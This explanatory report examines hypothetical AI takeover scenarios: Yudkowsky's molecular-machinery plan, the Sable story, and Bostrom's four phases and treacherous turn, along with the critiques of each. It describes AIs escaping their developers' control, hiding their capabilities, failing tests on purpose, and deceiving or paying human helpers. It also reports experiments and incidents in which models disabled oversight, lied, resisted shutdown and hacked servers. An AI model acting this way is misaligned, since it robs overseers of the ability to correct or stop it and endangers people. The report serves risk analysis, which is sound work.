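# How a superintelligent AI might take physical control: takeover scenarios through human intermediaries and self-replicating machines

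## What the scenarios claim, link by link

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AIs gain control over the world that humans cannot reverse. The worry is about as old as computing, and Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all raised it. Most arguments that a takeover could happen are abstract, and they typically present disaster as the default outcome once someone has built a superintelligence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) points out that they also typically leave out the physical route to catastrophe.

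A few writers have described, step by step, how an AI might take physical control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, has published versions of one scenario since *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out another, in four phases, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). In both, the AI starts with only a computer and an internet connection and ends up controlling machines that can build more machines. To get there, it needs money, hardware and help from several people.

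### Superintelligence, misalignment and takeover

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in virtually every cognitive task, including persuasion and engineering as well as mathematics. *The Problem* (2024), a position statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, explicitly includes economic, scientific and military ability. No AI meets this standard yet, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that current models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Part of the case for expecting a superintelligence rests on hardware. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, as MIRI notes, and developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips.

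A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended. A "goal" here is an outcome that the system's behaviour keeps tending towards, and the term does not imply consciousness. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways misalignment can arise without anyone building anything malicious. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, but no more accurate. A system may also draw the wrong lesson from sound training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

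An AI could in principle become very powerful through honest trade, so takeover needs a stricter definition than it has in everyday talk. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published in September 2025, defines it as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power without buying it from humans in deals that the AIs largely keep. Official documents more often use the broader phrase "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it whenever AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An AI that nobody could switch off would qualify even if it governed nothing. The phrase can also cover a gradual process in which people hand over jobs and decisions until little is left for them to decide. In the scenarios of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, by contrast, the AI acts to get control.

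### Takeover without extinction

Popular accounts tend to treat takeover and human extinction as the same thing, and some specialists expect takeover to lead to extinction. MIRI holds that extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. Greenblatt thought extinction less likely. Given a takeover by misaligned AIs, he put the chance of literal extinction at around 25 percent and expected about half of the people then alive to die.

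The reasoning behind those numbers, which Greenblatt called speculative, starts from an AI with complete power and no interest in people. Such an AI would probably kill everyone as a by-product of industrial expansion, by using up the land, energy and air that people need. But keeping humans alive might delay the expansion by less than a month and take well under a billionth of the resources that the AI could eventually reach in space, so even a slight preference for human survival might be enough to save them. That depends on how slight the preference is, because a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy, and the AI might well prefer other uses of a galaxy to keeping humanity alive.

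Killing everyone may also be harder than ruling them. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, described how a small team tried to work out whether an AI could cause human extinction. They started with the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for any scenario to be a conclusive threat, and concluded that causing extinction would be immensely difficult, though possible. The AI would need an objective that included extinction, control over key physical systems, humans who would help it and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating once no humans were left to support it. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, replied that an AI that had already taken control could take its time because humans would probably never regain control,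 which would make the takeover the decisive event.

A takeover could have many outcomes short of extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) mentions permanent dystopias and the permanent, complete marginalisation of humanity. Past events, if they are any guide, also point to outcomes short of extinction. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) set rough starting odds using sets of events to which an AI takeover might plausibly belong. The expected degree of AI control over the world was well above the odds of extinction.

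### The six links

Stripped of their particulars, the scenarios share a chain of six claims.

1. A superintelligence exists and is misaligned.
2. It seeks resources. The argument for this is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share certain intermediate goals, such as survival and resources, because those help with nearly everything else.
3. It gains money and computers. More computers allow it to run more copies of itself or to think faster, and money buys things that it cannot make online.
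4. It gets people to do physical work. Anyone who does so is a human intermediary, whether deceived, paid, coerced or willing. An accomplice is an intermediary who knows that an AI is in charge and helps anyway.
5. It obtains machines that build more machines. A self-replicating machine is a machine, or a set of machines, that can build working copies of itself from raw materials and energy. It might be smaller than a bacterium, as in Yudkowsky's versions, or it might be an entire industry of mines, factories and robots.
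6. It becomes strong enough that humans cannot stop it. Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination is a decisive strategic advantage.

Each link supplies something the next one needs, but the AI may not have to achieve every link itself. For example, a company may give its AI a great many computers, which would provide most of what the third link requires. The six claims are not all about the AI's abilities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for loss of control: an AI must be capable of undermining human control, it must have a propensity to do so, and people must deploy it where it has or can gain the opportunity. The first two links are mostly about propensity. The later ones are about capability, but their difficulty depends on whether the AI starts with permission to open accounts, spend money and run code, or has to get around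 people who refuse it, which is a matter of opportunity.

Critics mainly argue that each of these links requires an unlikely jump, either in what the AI can do or in what the world lets it do, and that the scenarios assume these jumps without showing how an AI would make them.

### Why the physical links matter

An AI clever enough to reach the third link still depends on people to maintain the equipment it runs on. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, has described this dependence in detail. Data centres draw on a grid whose power stations have human crews and whose parts wear out. The chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key firms at each step. Much of the knowledge involved exists only in the minds of engineers who learned it by apprenticeship.

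People who discovered what such an AI was doing could therefore cut its power or stop supplying its chips. An AI that killed everyone at this stage would also destroy the system that sustains it, which AI Impacts likens to murder-suicide.

There are ways round this, but each has a drawback. The AI could learn to run the whole supply chain by itself, but it could not be confident of success without trying, and people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than one lying about its goals. It could persuade or enslave the workers it needs, but it would need nearly all the relevant specialists, spread over many countries, to cooperate, which is far harder than winning over a smaller group of its own choosing. Or the AI might not care about its own future. The argument would then fail, but so would much of the reason for expecting the AI to gather resources in the first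 place.

AI's dependence on human labor is better protection against extinction than against takeover. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, coined the term "self-sufficient AI" in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 for AI systems and machinery that could keep running and multiplying if all humans died. AIs would have to become self-sufficient before wiping out the last person, but Cotra added that they could take power earlier, since they might rule securely while humans still did key physical jobs for them.

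The security of such an arrangement would depend partly on how many people it needs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree on the number by a factor of thousands. Cotra finds it plausible that a large AI population could get by with millions of robots and only thousands of humans, who would wear cameras and earpieces and do as the AI told them. Lee guesses tens of millions of humans, because mines in distant countries, telephone poles and crawl spaces would each need somebody on site for the one percent of the job that a robot cannot do. Keeping that many people deceived or obedient would be much harder.

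### The arithmetic of doubling

The fifth link carries so much weight because machines that copy themselves multiply exponentially. If a population doubles in a fixed time T, its size after a time t is

N = N0 × 2^(t/T)

where N0 is the number at the start. T is the doubling time. Cotra gives the example of humanoid robots whose production doubles every year, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. Take a population that grows at that pace, so that N0 is 1,000 and T is one year. After ten years there are about a million robots, and after twenty years about a billion. If T were one month, the billion would arrive in twenty months.

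The starting number matters little by comparison. Starting with one robot instead of a thousand adds only ten doublings, which take ten years in the slow case and ten months in the fast one. People might also react late, because ten doublings before the end, the population is only about a thousandth of its final size and may look like a curiosity.

All this assumes that T stays fixed. In practice, a growing population of machines would run short of energy and materials, and machines break. Lee emphasizes repair. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is of little use, and if robots failed faster than they could build replacements, their number would fall.

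### What could count as evidence

No takeover has happened, so nobody can estimate its frequency from past cases. The evidence is indirect, and different kinds bear on different links.

Philosophical and formal theory can show that a conclusion, such as resource-seeking, follows from stated assumptions about an agent, but not that any real AI fits those assumptions. Physical calculations can show whether the laws of nature permit a proposed machine and how fast it could run, but not whether anyone could build it. Laboratory results show what chemists and engineers have made so far. A superintelligence could make at least that much, but the results don't establish a maximum. Similarly, industrial data show how fast factories and robot fleets have grown under human management, but not how short the doubling time could be under a superintelligence.

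Experiments with AI systems can show that a behaviour is possible under set conditions, and sometimes how often it occurs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a test in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. That instruction makes the result a poor guide to ordinary use. Models also now regularly identify test prompts as tests, so good behaviour in an experiment may not carry over either. Recorded incidents avoid part of this problem because nobody staged them. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and hacked into another company's servers. This shows that AI systems can do such a thing unasked, but not that they could do it to everyone at once or keep what they gained. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety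 Research Priorities* (2026) recommends watching for precursors of this kind, including autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown, to help assess an unprecedented event more concretely.

Expert judgement is the only kind of evidence that covers the whole chain, and it is the hardest to check. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has said 10 to 20 percent. He has also said that anyone who offers such a number is "just giving you their gut feeling".

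## Yudkowsky's scenario, from 2008 to 2025

Yudkowsky wrote the first full version of the scenario in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 essay collection. When he drafted the chapter (Yudkowsky, 2006), he could find no major works on AI as a global risk to cite. Much of the chapter is about the mistakes people make when they think about intelligence, and the scenario briefly illustrates how quickly an AI could get from thinking to acting.

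### One week and one helper

The AI in Yudkowsky (2008) has just become far more intelligent than any human, and it can use the internet. It takes these steps:

1. It solves the protein folding problem, which means working out what shape a protein will take from its chemical sequence, well enough to design new proteins for particular jobs.
2. It orders molecules of its own design from commercial laboratories, which send them by post.
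3. It finds one person whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into combining them.
4. The mixture forms a very primitive molecular system that can follow instructions.
5. That system builds a better one, which builds a better one again, until the AI has self-replicating machines that work molecule by molecule.

Yudkowsky imagined that this would take about a week from the moment the AI could solve protein folding.

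The first step assumes that the AI can solve a hard problem in biochemistry by reasoning, with few or no new experiments. The second assumes that a business will fill a stranger's order without working out what it is for. The third needs only one person, but that person must do the job correctly without understanding it. The fourth assumes that the AI's designs work almost at the first attempt, since a week that includes time in the post allows perhaps one or two deliveries. The fifth assumes that soft, protein-like machinery can lead step by step to molecular assemblers, which are proposed nanometre-scale machines that build structures by placing molecules where they are wanted. Whether anyone could build such machines has long been disputed.

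Yudkowsky chose molecular machinery because he wanted what he called "rapid infrastructure", a way to change the physical world quickly and on a large scale. Molecular operations are fast, and atoms are a ready supply of precise parts. Speed mattered because he pictured an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person. It could do as much thinking in a week as a human could in 19,000 years, so the courier would be the slow part of the plan. Once it had molecular machines, it would no longer have to wait for people. Yudkowsky wrote that it could also do without "marching robot armies or blackmail or subtle economic coercion". It might already have used blackmail in step three, however.

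### The 2022 version

Between 2008 and 2022, Yudkowsky retold the story with small variations, including one in which the superintelligence did not use money. The best-known retelling is a few sentences in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would kill everyone. In MIRI's edition of the list, *AGI Ruin*, the scenario illustrates the second item's broader claim that a sufficiently capable AI with any reasonably wide channel for affecting the world would not find it difficult to become overwhelmingly powerful without relying on human infrastructure.

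The first steps are the same as in 2008. The AI gets onto the internet, orders molecules and finds somebody to combine them. This time it bribes or persuades the helper, who "has no idea they're dealing with an AGI". Yudkowsky no longer treats protein folding as an obstacle. Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve it, and he remarked that this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He also gives no timetable.

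The 2022 version has a more specific ending. The first molecular system builds "diamondoid bacteria", bacteria-sized machines made of stiff, diamond-like carbon structures. They copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world unnoticed, and kill everybody at the same moment. The AI strikes first and on purpose, whereas in the 2008 chapter the deaths were closer to a side effect, since people are made of atoms that the AI could use for something else.

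The argument relies heavily on the machines needing only sunlight and air. If they ran on anything scarcer, they would need mines, transport and power stations, which people own and could cut off. Because they need none of these, one person doing one small job is enough to free the AI from the dependence on human labour that AI Impacts described.

Nanotechnology is only an example, however. The third item on the list gives other points at which an AI would become too dangerous to get wrong. It might be smart enough to build something smarter than itself on computers it had hacked. It might be able to treat people as "manipulable machinery", in which case a two-way conversation would be enough. Or somebody might authorise it to build the molecular system, and then it would not need to deceive a helper.

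### Sable

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave the scenario its longest treatment in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The second part, "One Extinction Scenario", is a story set in the near future. According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, a company called Galvanic finishes training an advanced reasoning model named Sable. Unlike earlier AIs, Sable has a long-term memory, performs better the more chips it runs on in parallel, and reasons in strings of numbers instead of words, which makes its thinking hard for the company to read.

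While working on a large collection of mathematics problems that Galvanic has assigned it, Sable also plans how to escape the company's control. It ends up running on computers that Galvanic does not oversee. It acquires money, which lets it get people to do things for it, and most of them have no idea what they are working for. It then creates a pandemic, which comes in several waves. The survivors are short of workers and desperate for cures, so they hand more and more of the economy to AIs and robots. Sable develops its own microscopic machinery only near the end, after which it no longer needs people.

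The 2025 scenario keeps some of the 2008 plan. The AI still begins with computers and an internet connection, hides what it is doing, uses people who do not understand the job, and finishes with tiny machines that multiply. But the one-week timetable is gone, as is the direct jump from a parcel to nanotechnology. Molecular machines, which were the AI's first physical move in 2008, are now among its last.

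Sable starts out much less capable than the AI of the 2008 chapter. It cannot work out how to build a molecular assembler in a few days, so it needs more human help. The 2008 AI needed one helper for one task, whereas Sable uses a large workforce and later an entire society that keeps its hardware running because people think they have no choice. The middle of the story now also relies on robots and economic dependence, which the 2008 AI could do without.

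This makes the scenario easier to believe in one way, because Sable can act before it gets any exotic chemistry right, so a chemist's objection no longer rules out the scenario's first step. But it also makes the scenario harder to believe, because every additional worker and month gives people another chance to notice, whereas the 2008 AI had to keep its secret from one person for a week.

### How people received the story

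The book was an instant bestseller, with praise from people as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Specialists were more divided. The blog Astral Codex Ten opened its *Book Review* by recalling that its author, while giving out grants for AI safety, had asked MIRI why he should fund them and not one of the newer groups. MIRI answered "moral clarity". The reviewer counted himself among the majority in the field, who are uncertain and confused. That difference matters when reading about Sable, because a story can follow only one outcome at each step, even if its writers or readers are unsure about the others.

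AI in Context, a video series from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, filmed the story but changed parts of it. According to its list of differences from the book, some changes were made for length, because the video had 40 minutes to cover both the plot and the book's main arguments. Others were meant to bring Sable closer to existing systems. The book gives Sable several abilities, such as reasoning in raw numbers, that the most powerful models did not have but plausibly could within a few years.

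80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists the research behind the film, including experiments in which models resisted being shut down, schemed, or pretended to share their trainers' aims, and a case in which a model seemed to realise it was being tested. These findings are good reason to take the opening of the story seriously, but they have little bearing on whether an AI could build anything.

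Another objection is that the story starts too early, and that if Sable appeared some years later, the world would have better defences. Companies might use AI to harden their networks, and regulators might stop firms from supplying dangerous molecules. The book's online supplement replies in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* that even a little more security would take a herculean effort, and that humanity's present efforts are far smaller and "fully ineffective for this purpose". Rules in one country would not bind suppliers in another, and a smart enough AI might get past whatever checks the suppliers used.

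The answer is convincing about present defences. It is less convincing about the scenario, because even a check that only sometimes catches a suspicious order would be a serious problem for an AI that, like Sable, has to stay hidden throughout a long plan. Such a check would matter much less to the AI of 2008, which places very few orders.

In September 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien looked back at the book in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They pointed to that summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents, which had worked together to get resources and internet access, and to a similar incident at Anthropic in which agents deceived people. These incidents look a good deal like Sable's first steps, and they happened sooner than many of the book's readers would have guessed. Neither involved anything like the later steps, in which the AI uses its access to build machinery.

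### Predicting the result without the route

Neither the diamondoid bacteria nor Sable is a forecast. In a note on how a superintelligence might take over, MIRI calls predicting the details "a relatively doomed venture". This is partly because a superintelligence would search many more options than people can and build one discovery on another until the results were far from anything we understand. It would also have reason to prefer plans that nobody had foreseen, because those are harder to defend against.

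The note does describe some general features that seem relatively likely. A superintelligence would act covertly until it was confident of winning, and anything it did openly would probably be meant to distract people or cause chaos. It would improve itself and acquire more hardware. Where it needed physical work done, it would manipulate people, which could be as simple as paying someone online for a task without revealing its purpose or that an AI was behind it. It would do research, by reading and by experiment, and build something small that copies itself quickly.

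MIRI expects the AI to need humans only briefly, if at all. People are already handing infrastructure over to AI, or to systems that an AI could hack, and the AI could get people to help it build faster infrastructure of its own by paying or tricking them. Sable's long reliance on human society is therefore at the slow end of what MIRI envisions.

The note bases its case for self-copying machinery on biology. Algae work like solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day, and trees make building material largely from air. A single machine with the mass of a bacterium, about a trillionth of a gram, would need 60 doublings to become a tonne of machines and another 30 to become a billion tonnes. At one doubling a day, all 90 would take three months if nothing slowed the growth.

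### The lower bound

Each version of the scenario is meant as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, which is the reason for describing it even though the details are unpredictable. MIRI calls the nanotechnology example in "AGI Ruin" a lower bound, and Yudkowsky had the same idea in 2008. After describing his plan, he wrote that he might find a better one if he had thousands of years to think, and added, "I don't know. I'm not that smart."

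If a human can describe one route to physical power that would work, a superintelligence could find that route too, along with many that no human would think of. It would take the one that serves it best, so it would do at least as well as the human plan. Showing that the human plan is clumsy or slow doesn't weaken the argument, because the AI would presumably notice this too and do something else.

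The plans of 2008 and 2022 set a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do only if they would work. The 2008 chapter contains a comparison that applies here, though Yudkowsky used it to make a different point. A civil engineer may calculate that a bridge carries at least 30 tons without knowing the exact limit. But Yudkowsky wrote that to assert even this vaguer figure rigorously, the engineer may need much the same theory as for an exact one. A lower bound on a superintelligence's abilities also needs proof. If nobody can build a molecular assembler, or if no AI could design one without years of failed attempts, the two plans do not establish that bound.

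As a fallback, MIRI's note argues that a superintelligence could at least match the engineering already found in living things, and that this would be enough to displace humans quickly. This is a firmer starting point than diamondoid machinery, because algae already exist. But algae prove only that physics allows such machines. They took billions of years to evolve, and their existence does not show how much time or how many experiments a designer would need to make an organism that does a human's job.

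Physical law also makes the AI a little less mysterious than MIRI suggests. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that a superintelligence would have to obey the conservation of energy, and would need an energy industry with equipment to draw on the sun or some other source. Its inventions might therefore look familiar. If so, people could watch for some signs of a takeover without having to guess the AI's plan. This would be less useful if the AI relied on a cloud of microscopic solar-powered machines, which would be harder to see than a new power station.

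### The chess analogy

Chess is the usual example of how someone can predict the outcome of a struggle but not its course. A beginner playing a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's every move, because anyone who could would play just as well. The beginner can still predict that the grandmaster will win. The argument is that humans can likewise expect to lose to a hostile superintelligence without being able to say how.

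In games, a gap in ability can open suddenly. MIRI points out that within a year, AI went from never having won a Go match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. The analogy is at least right that a person who tries and fails to think of the AI's winning move has learned very little, because a beginner can't see a grandmaster's winning move either.

Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, thinks the comparison with chess misleads people about the physical world. In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) accepts that superintelligence is possible, but complains that accounts of extinction spend tens of thousands of words on how the AI becomes superintelligent and misaligned, and only two or three vague paragraphs on how it kills everyone. Kaveh argues that a smarter opponent will always find a way to win at chess,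 but that friction and material bottlenecks limit what it can do in the physical world. Moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and preparing a worldwide attack without being caught would, in Kaveh's view, require impossible logistics.

Kaveh also suspects that such writers are extending the idea of hacking a computer to the whole physical world. Yudkowsky did so explicitly in the 2008 chapter. He compared the AI's task to combining weak vulnerabilities in a computer system to gain complete control of it, and advised choosing another path whenever one is blocked.

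The programmer George Hotz, who says he once believed in this kind of takeover, had made a similar complaint a few months before, based on his experience making hardware. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, written under his pen name, geohot (2026), he says that suppliers send the wrong part and that a component fails after 20 minutes for no obvious reason. A chip takes three months to make, and a boat from China takes three weeks, however much intelligence is on board. He allows that these problems are manageable, but says that human speed is generally not the limiting factor.

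How much this weakens the scenario depends on the version. Kaveh mainly targets *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which the AI covers the land with factories and solar panels, and that AI would have to haul steel. Yudkowsky chose diamondoid bacteria to avoid this problem, since they would gather their materials from the air wherever they were. Readers who believe such bacteria are possible can therefore take Kaveh's bottlenecks as a reason for the AI to prefer nanotechnology, while those who don't can conclude that the main alternative, building factories, is blocked as well.

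Friction is still a problem for the nanotechnology route until the AI has a machine that can copy itself. The first molecular system has to be made by ordinary laboratories and an ordinary person, so specifications can be wrong and deliveries can be late. One bad batch would use up most of the week that Yudkowsky's scenario allows, but it would not necessarily end the plan if nobody noticed the failure and the AI could try again.

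The chess analogy also leaves out the starting position. A strong player can give up a queen and still beat a beginner, but no player can checkmate with a lone king. So whether the cleverer side can win also depends on what it has to work with. An AI with a bank account, a great many computers and its makers' trust has more resources than one in a sealed test. We can't judge from the chess analogy whether those resources are enough, so the lower bound has to help answer that. If there is a route from an internet connection to self-replicating machines, the AI can win and will probably find the way, but being cleverer won't create a route if none exists.

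Yudkowsky would say that this underrates intelligence, because it treats the available tools as fixed. Yudkowsky wrote that people who think intelligence is no match for a gun talk "as if guns had grown on trees". Humans had no great advantage in claws or teeth, and nobody watching them among the lions and wolves would have predicted that they would invent tanks. This is a fair answer to anyone who counts only what the AI has on its first day. It is less useful for judging how quickly an AI could invent new tools, since humans took a very long time to get from their first tools to the tank.

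Another doubt is whether skill at one task carries over to another. *The bullseye framework* gives the example of Bobby Fischer, the world chess champion, whose wild conspiracy theories did no harm to his chess. Training removes the flaws that affect an AI's main work but may leave others, so an AI could be excellent at its job and still be bad at taking over the world. One reader replied that developers may well train AIs in the relevant skills, such as strategic planning, influencing people and controlling physical systems. A superintelligence, as defined in this report, has all of these skills, so the objection is about whether the first AI to attempt a takeover will be superintelligent.

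Some years earlier, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued against this picture in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They reject the idea of an AI that wins by playing "3-dimensional chess", and one of their themes is how hard it is to predict the future. A long plan depends on a chain of predictions, so if the world is unpredictable enough, seeing further ahead than anyone else may be worth less than it is in chess, where every legal move does exactly what the player intends.

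How much safety such difficulties provide depends partly on how they combine. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Jake Steckler (2026), who commanded a company in the US military, concedes that no single obstacle to an AI takeover is insurmountable. Steckler argues that this makes it easy to dismiss each one as something a superintelligence would overcome, but the AI has to overcome all of them, and its chances shrink with each one. Yudkowsky instead describes many possible routes, of which the AI needs only one. Both can be right about part of the problem. Extra routes help the AI a great deal when they fail for different reasons, but much less when they all depend on the same difficult step, such as doing a lot of physical work before anyone shuts the AI down.

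## Bostrom's four phases and the idea of a decisive lead

Yudkowsky's 2008 story starts with an AI that is already far more intelligent than any human. Bostrom's scenario, in the sixth chapter of *Superintelligence*, starts earlier, with the research that produces such an AI. Bostrom gives Yudkowsky's plan as one example of what might happen next. He assumes that the AI wants to take control, an assumption he defends in a later chapter, and that no other AI is its equal. People were arguing about the second assumption years before the book came out.

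### The four phases

In the pre-criticality phase, scientists build a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own intelligence. At first it depends on human programmers, who guide it and do most of the work. The AI gradually takes over more of this work, and the phase ends when it becomes better at designing AI than the programmers are.

In the recursive self-improvement phase, each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next one. Bostrom expects this to lead to an intelligence explosion, in which the AI's abilities increase rapidly. By the end of the phase it is strongly superintelligent, but it may have no control over anything in the outside world. It might be running on one isolated computer, where its makers could still shut it down. To reach the next phase, it makes a plan to get around them.

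During covert preparation, the AI hides its abilities and acts docile. If it has no internet connection, it persuades its keepers to give it one or hacks its way out. It can then spread to more computers to become smarter, and raise money legally or illegally. To affect the physical world, it can take over robots and automated laboratories, recruit people to act for it, or buy services. It needs secrecy because it is still too weak to survive open opposition. Bostrom also stipulates that the AI would not adopt a plan so stupid that present-day humans can see how it would fail.

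Overt implementation begins once the AI is strong enough to do without secrecy. The AI might start by killing everyone with weapons it had secretly developed and spread. If it was sure nobody could interfere, it might not target people at all, but they could still die as it covered the planet with power plants and computers, perhaps within days or weeks. Bostrom also mentions takeovers through politics, financial markets or existing weapons. These would not require the AI to invent new weapons, but he thinks they may be needlessly slow compared with building molecular machinery.

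Bostrom also considers how much intelligence each step of Yudkowsky's plan would take. Only designing the first molecules and improving on the first crude machines require superhuman ability. People find gullible strangers online and talk them into things every day, and devising the strategy took only human intelligence, since a human thought of it. Bostrom concludes that one human helper would probably be enough to complete the covert phase. But if molecular machinery isn't feasible, the AI would need a larger workforce, as Sable did.

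The order of the phases looks less certain now than it did in 2014. Bostrom allowed for developers who keep their AI isolated until it is superintelligent, but companies give their models internet access long before that. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's servers in 2026 took a third-phase step without having gone through the second phase. People therefore have a chance to notice such behaviour in systems too weak to follow it up, but a later, stronger system may not need to escape.

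### Six superpowers

Bostrom doubts that any familiar scale could measure a superintelligence. If we knew that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, he writes, we would still have no idea what it could do. He lists six tasks that would matter in a struggle for power, and says that an AI has a "cognitive superpower" if it is good enough at one of them.

| Superpower | What it would give the AI |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | A way to make itself smarter |
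| Strategizing | Plans that reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Human helpers, release from confinement, influence over states and organisations |
| Hacking | Computers, money and control of infrastructure |
| Technology research | Military force, surveillance and, later, space colonisation |
| Economic productivity | Wealth, which buys influence, services and hardware |

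For intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, "good enough" means that the AI substantially outperforms the rest of civilisation combined. For the other superpowers, it means that the AI is highly skilled compared with its rivals and targets, such as security experts. So only one agent can have a given superpower at a time. An AI that met this standard in technology research would by definition be close to winning, so the list describes what a takeover would require and is not evidence that any AI will meet those requirements.

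One superpower could be enough because each can help the AI acquire the others. Intelligence amplification is the clearest case, since an AI that can redesign itself can add whatever skills it lacks, including social ones. An AI that was only a brilliant strategist might get human researchers to make it smarter. Bostrom is less sure that an AI could excel at technology research alone, because designing machines may also require it to understand what users want, deal with unexpected faults and obtain materials.

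Bostrom argues from human history that intelligence leads to power, since a fairly small advance in mental ability over other animals led humans to dominate the Earth. The computer scientist Ernest Davis questions this step in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter. Davis replies that a much larger increase in brain size and complexity came before humans and had no such effect. He suggests that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. This is a good reason not to infer power from brain size, but it is a weaker objection when the AI is superhuman at engineering and persuasion, because elephants lack those skills.

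### Speed and the gap to the nearest rival

Whether the first superintelligence gets a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for world domination, depends on how quickly it improves and how far behind the next project is. Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as

dI/dt = O / R

where I is the system's intelligence, O is the skilled effort that goes into improving it, and R is how hard it is to improve, which he calls its recalcitrance. The effort comes partly from people and partly from the AI. When the AI starts to contribute more than everyone else put together, it has reached what Bostrom calls the crossover.

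In one of his examples, people supply a constant effort c, and the system gets easier to improve as it gets smarter (R = 1/I). Before the AI contributes to its own improvement, dI/dt = cI, and its ability doubles every 18 months. Once it does contribute, dI/dt = (c + I)I. Starting from the crossover, where I equals c, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and ability grows a thousandfold within 18 months.

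The result depends heavily on R. If R rose in proportion to I instead, an AI doing all the work itself would improve at a constant rate and there would be no explosion. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody knows how R behaves around human level. He thinks a fast or medium transition to superintelligence is more likely than a slow one, but he does not rule out a slow one.

To estimate the gap between rivals, Bostrom looks at six technology races of the twentieth century, including those for nuclear weapons and satellites. The runner-up was between about one month and 60 months behind. If an AI goes from human level to superintelligence in hours, days or weeks, a lead of a few months is enough for one project to complete the transition before any other starts it. If the transition takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

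The middle case is less obvious. Suppose a project takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months ahead. The leader finishes in month 12. The second project, which started in month 6, does not reach the crossover until month 15. The two projects overlap for half a year, but the leader still gets a decisive advantage because progress is so much faster after the crossover.

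Rivals can copy a leader, and governments can tax it, break it up or seize it. Bostrom replies that an AI would be harder to copy than a company, since its parts would have no wishes of their own and rivals could not bribe them for information. This advantage applies mainly once the AI runs its own project, because the humans running it before then can leak its secrets or leave for a competitor.

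A power with such a lead might also choose not to use it. The United States briefly had the only atomic bombs and did not try to conquer the world with them. Bostrom thinks an AI would be less restrained than people are by reluctance to stake everything on a gamble, by moral rules, and by fear of being overthrown by fellow conspirators. An AI that valued every extra bit of resources equally might take the gamble, and a single unified agent has no fellow conspirators.

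The lead might not have to look overwhelming in advance, either. In *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion of this chapter hosted by Katja Grace (2014), one reader cited Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires of millions with a few hundred men each. Others objected that disease and many local rebels had helped the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was later lead author on *AI 2027*, answered that an AI could also have local allies, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them.

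### The treacherous turn

Bostrom argues that an AI's good behavior in a closed test environment does not show that it is safe to release. An AI with hostile goals would also behave well there so that people would release it, and it would show its real goals only when it was too strong for them to stop. He calls this change the treacherous turn. Such an AI might also fail some tests on purpose to hide how capable it was.

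Deception is not always necessary. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years it gives useful answers and earns money, because it has no other way to please the sponsor. Then it becomes intelligent enough to think of putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. It had no secret plan before then, so even a perfect lie detector would have detected no deception.

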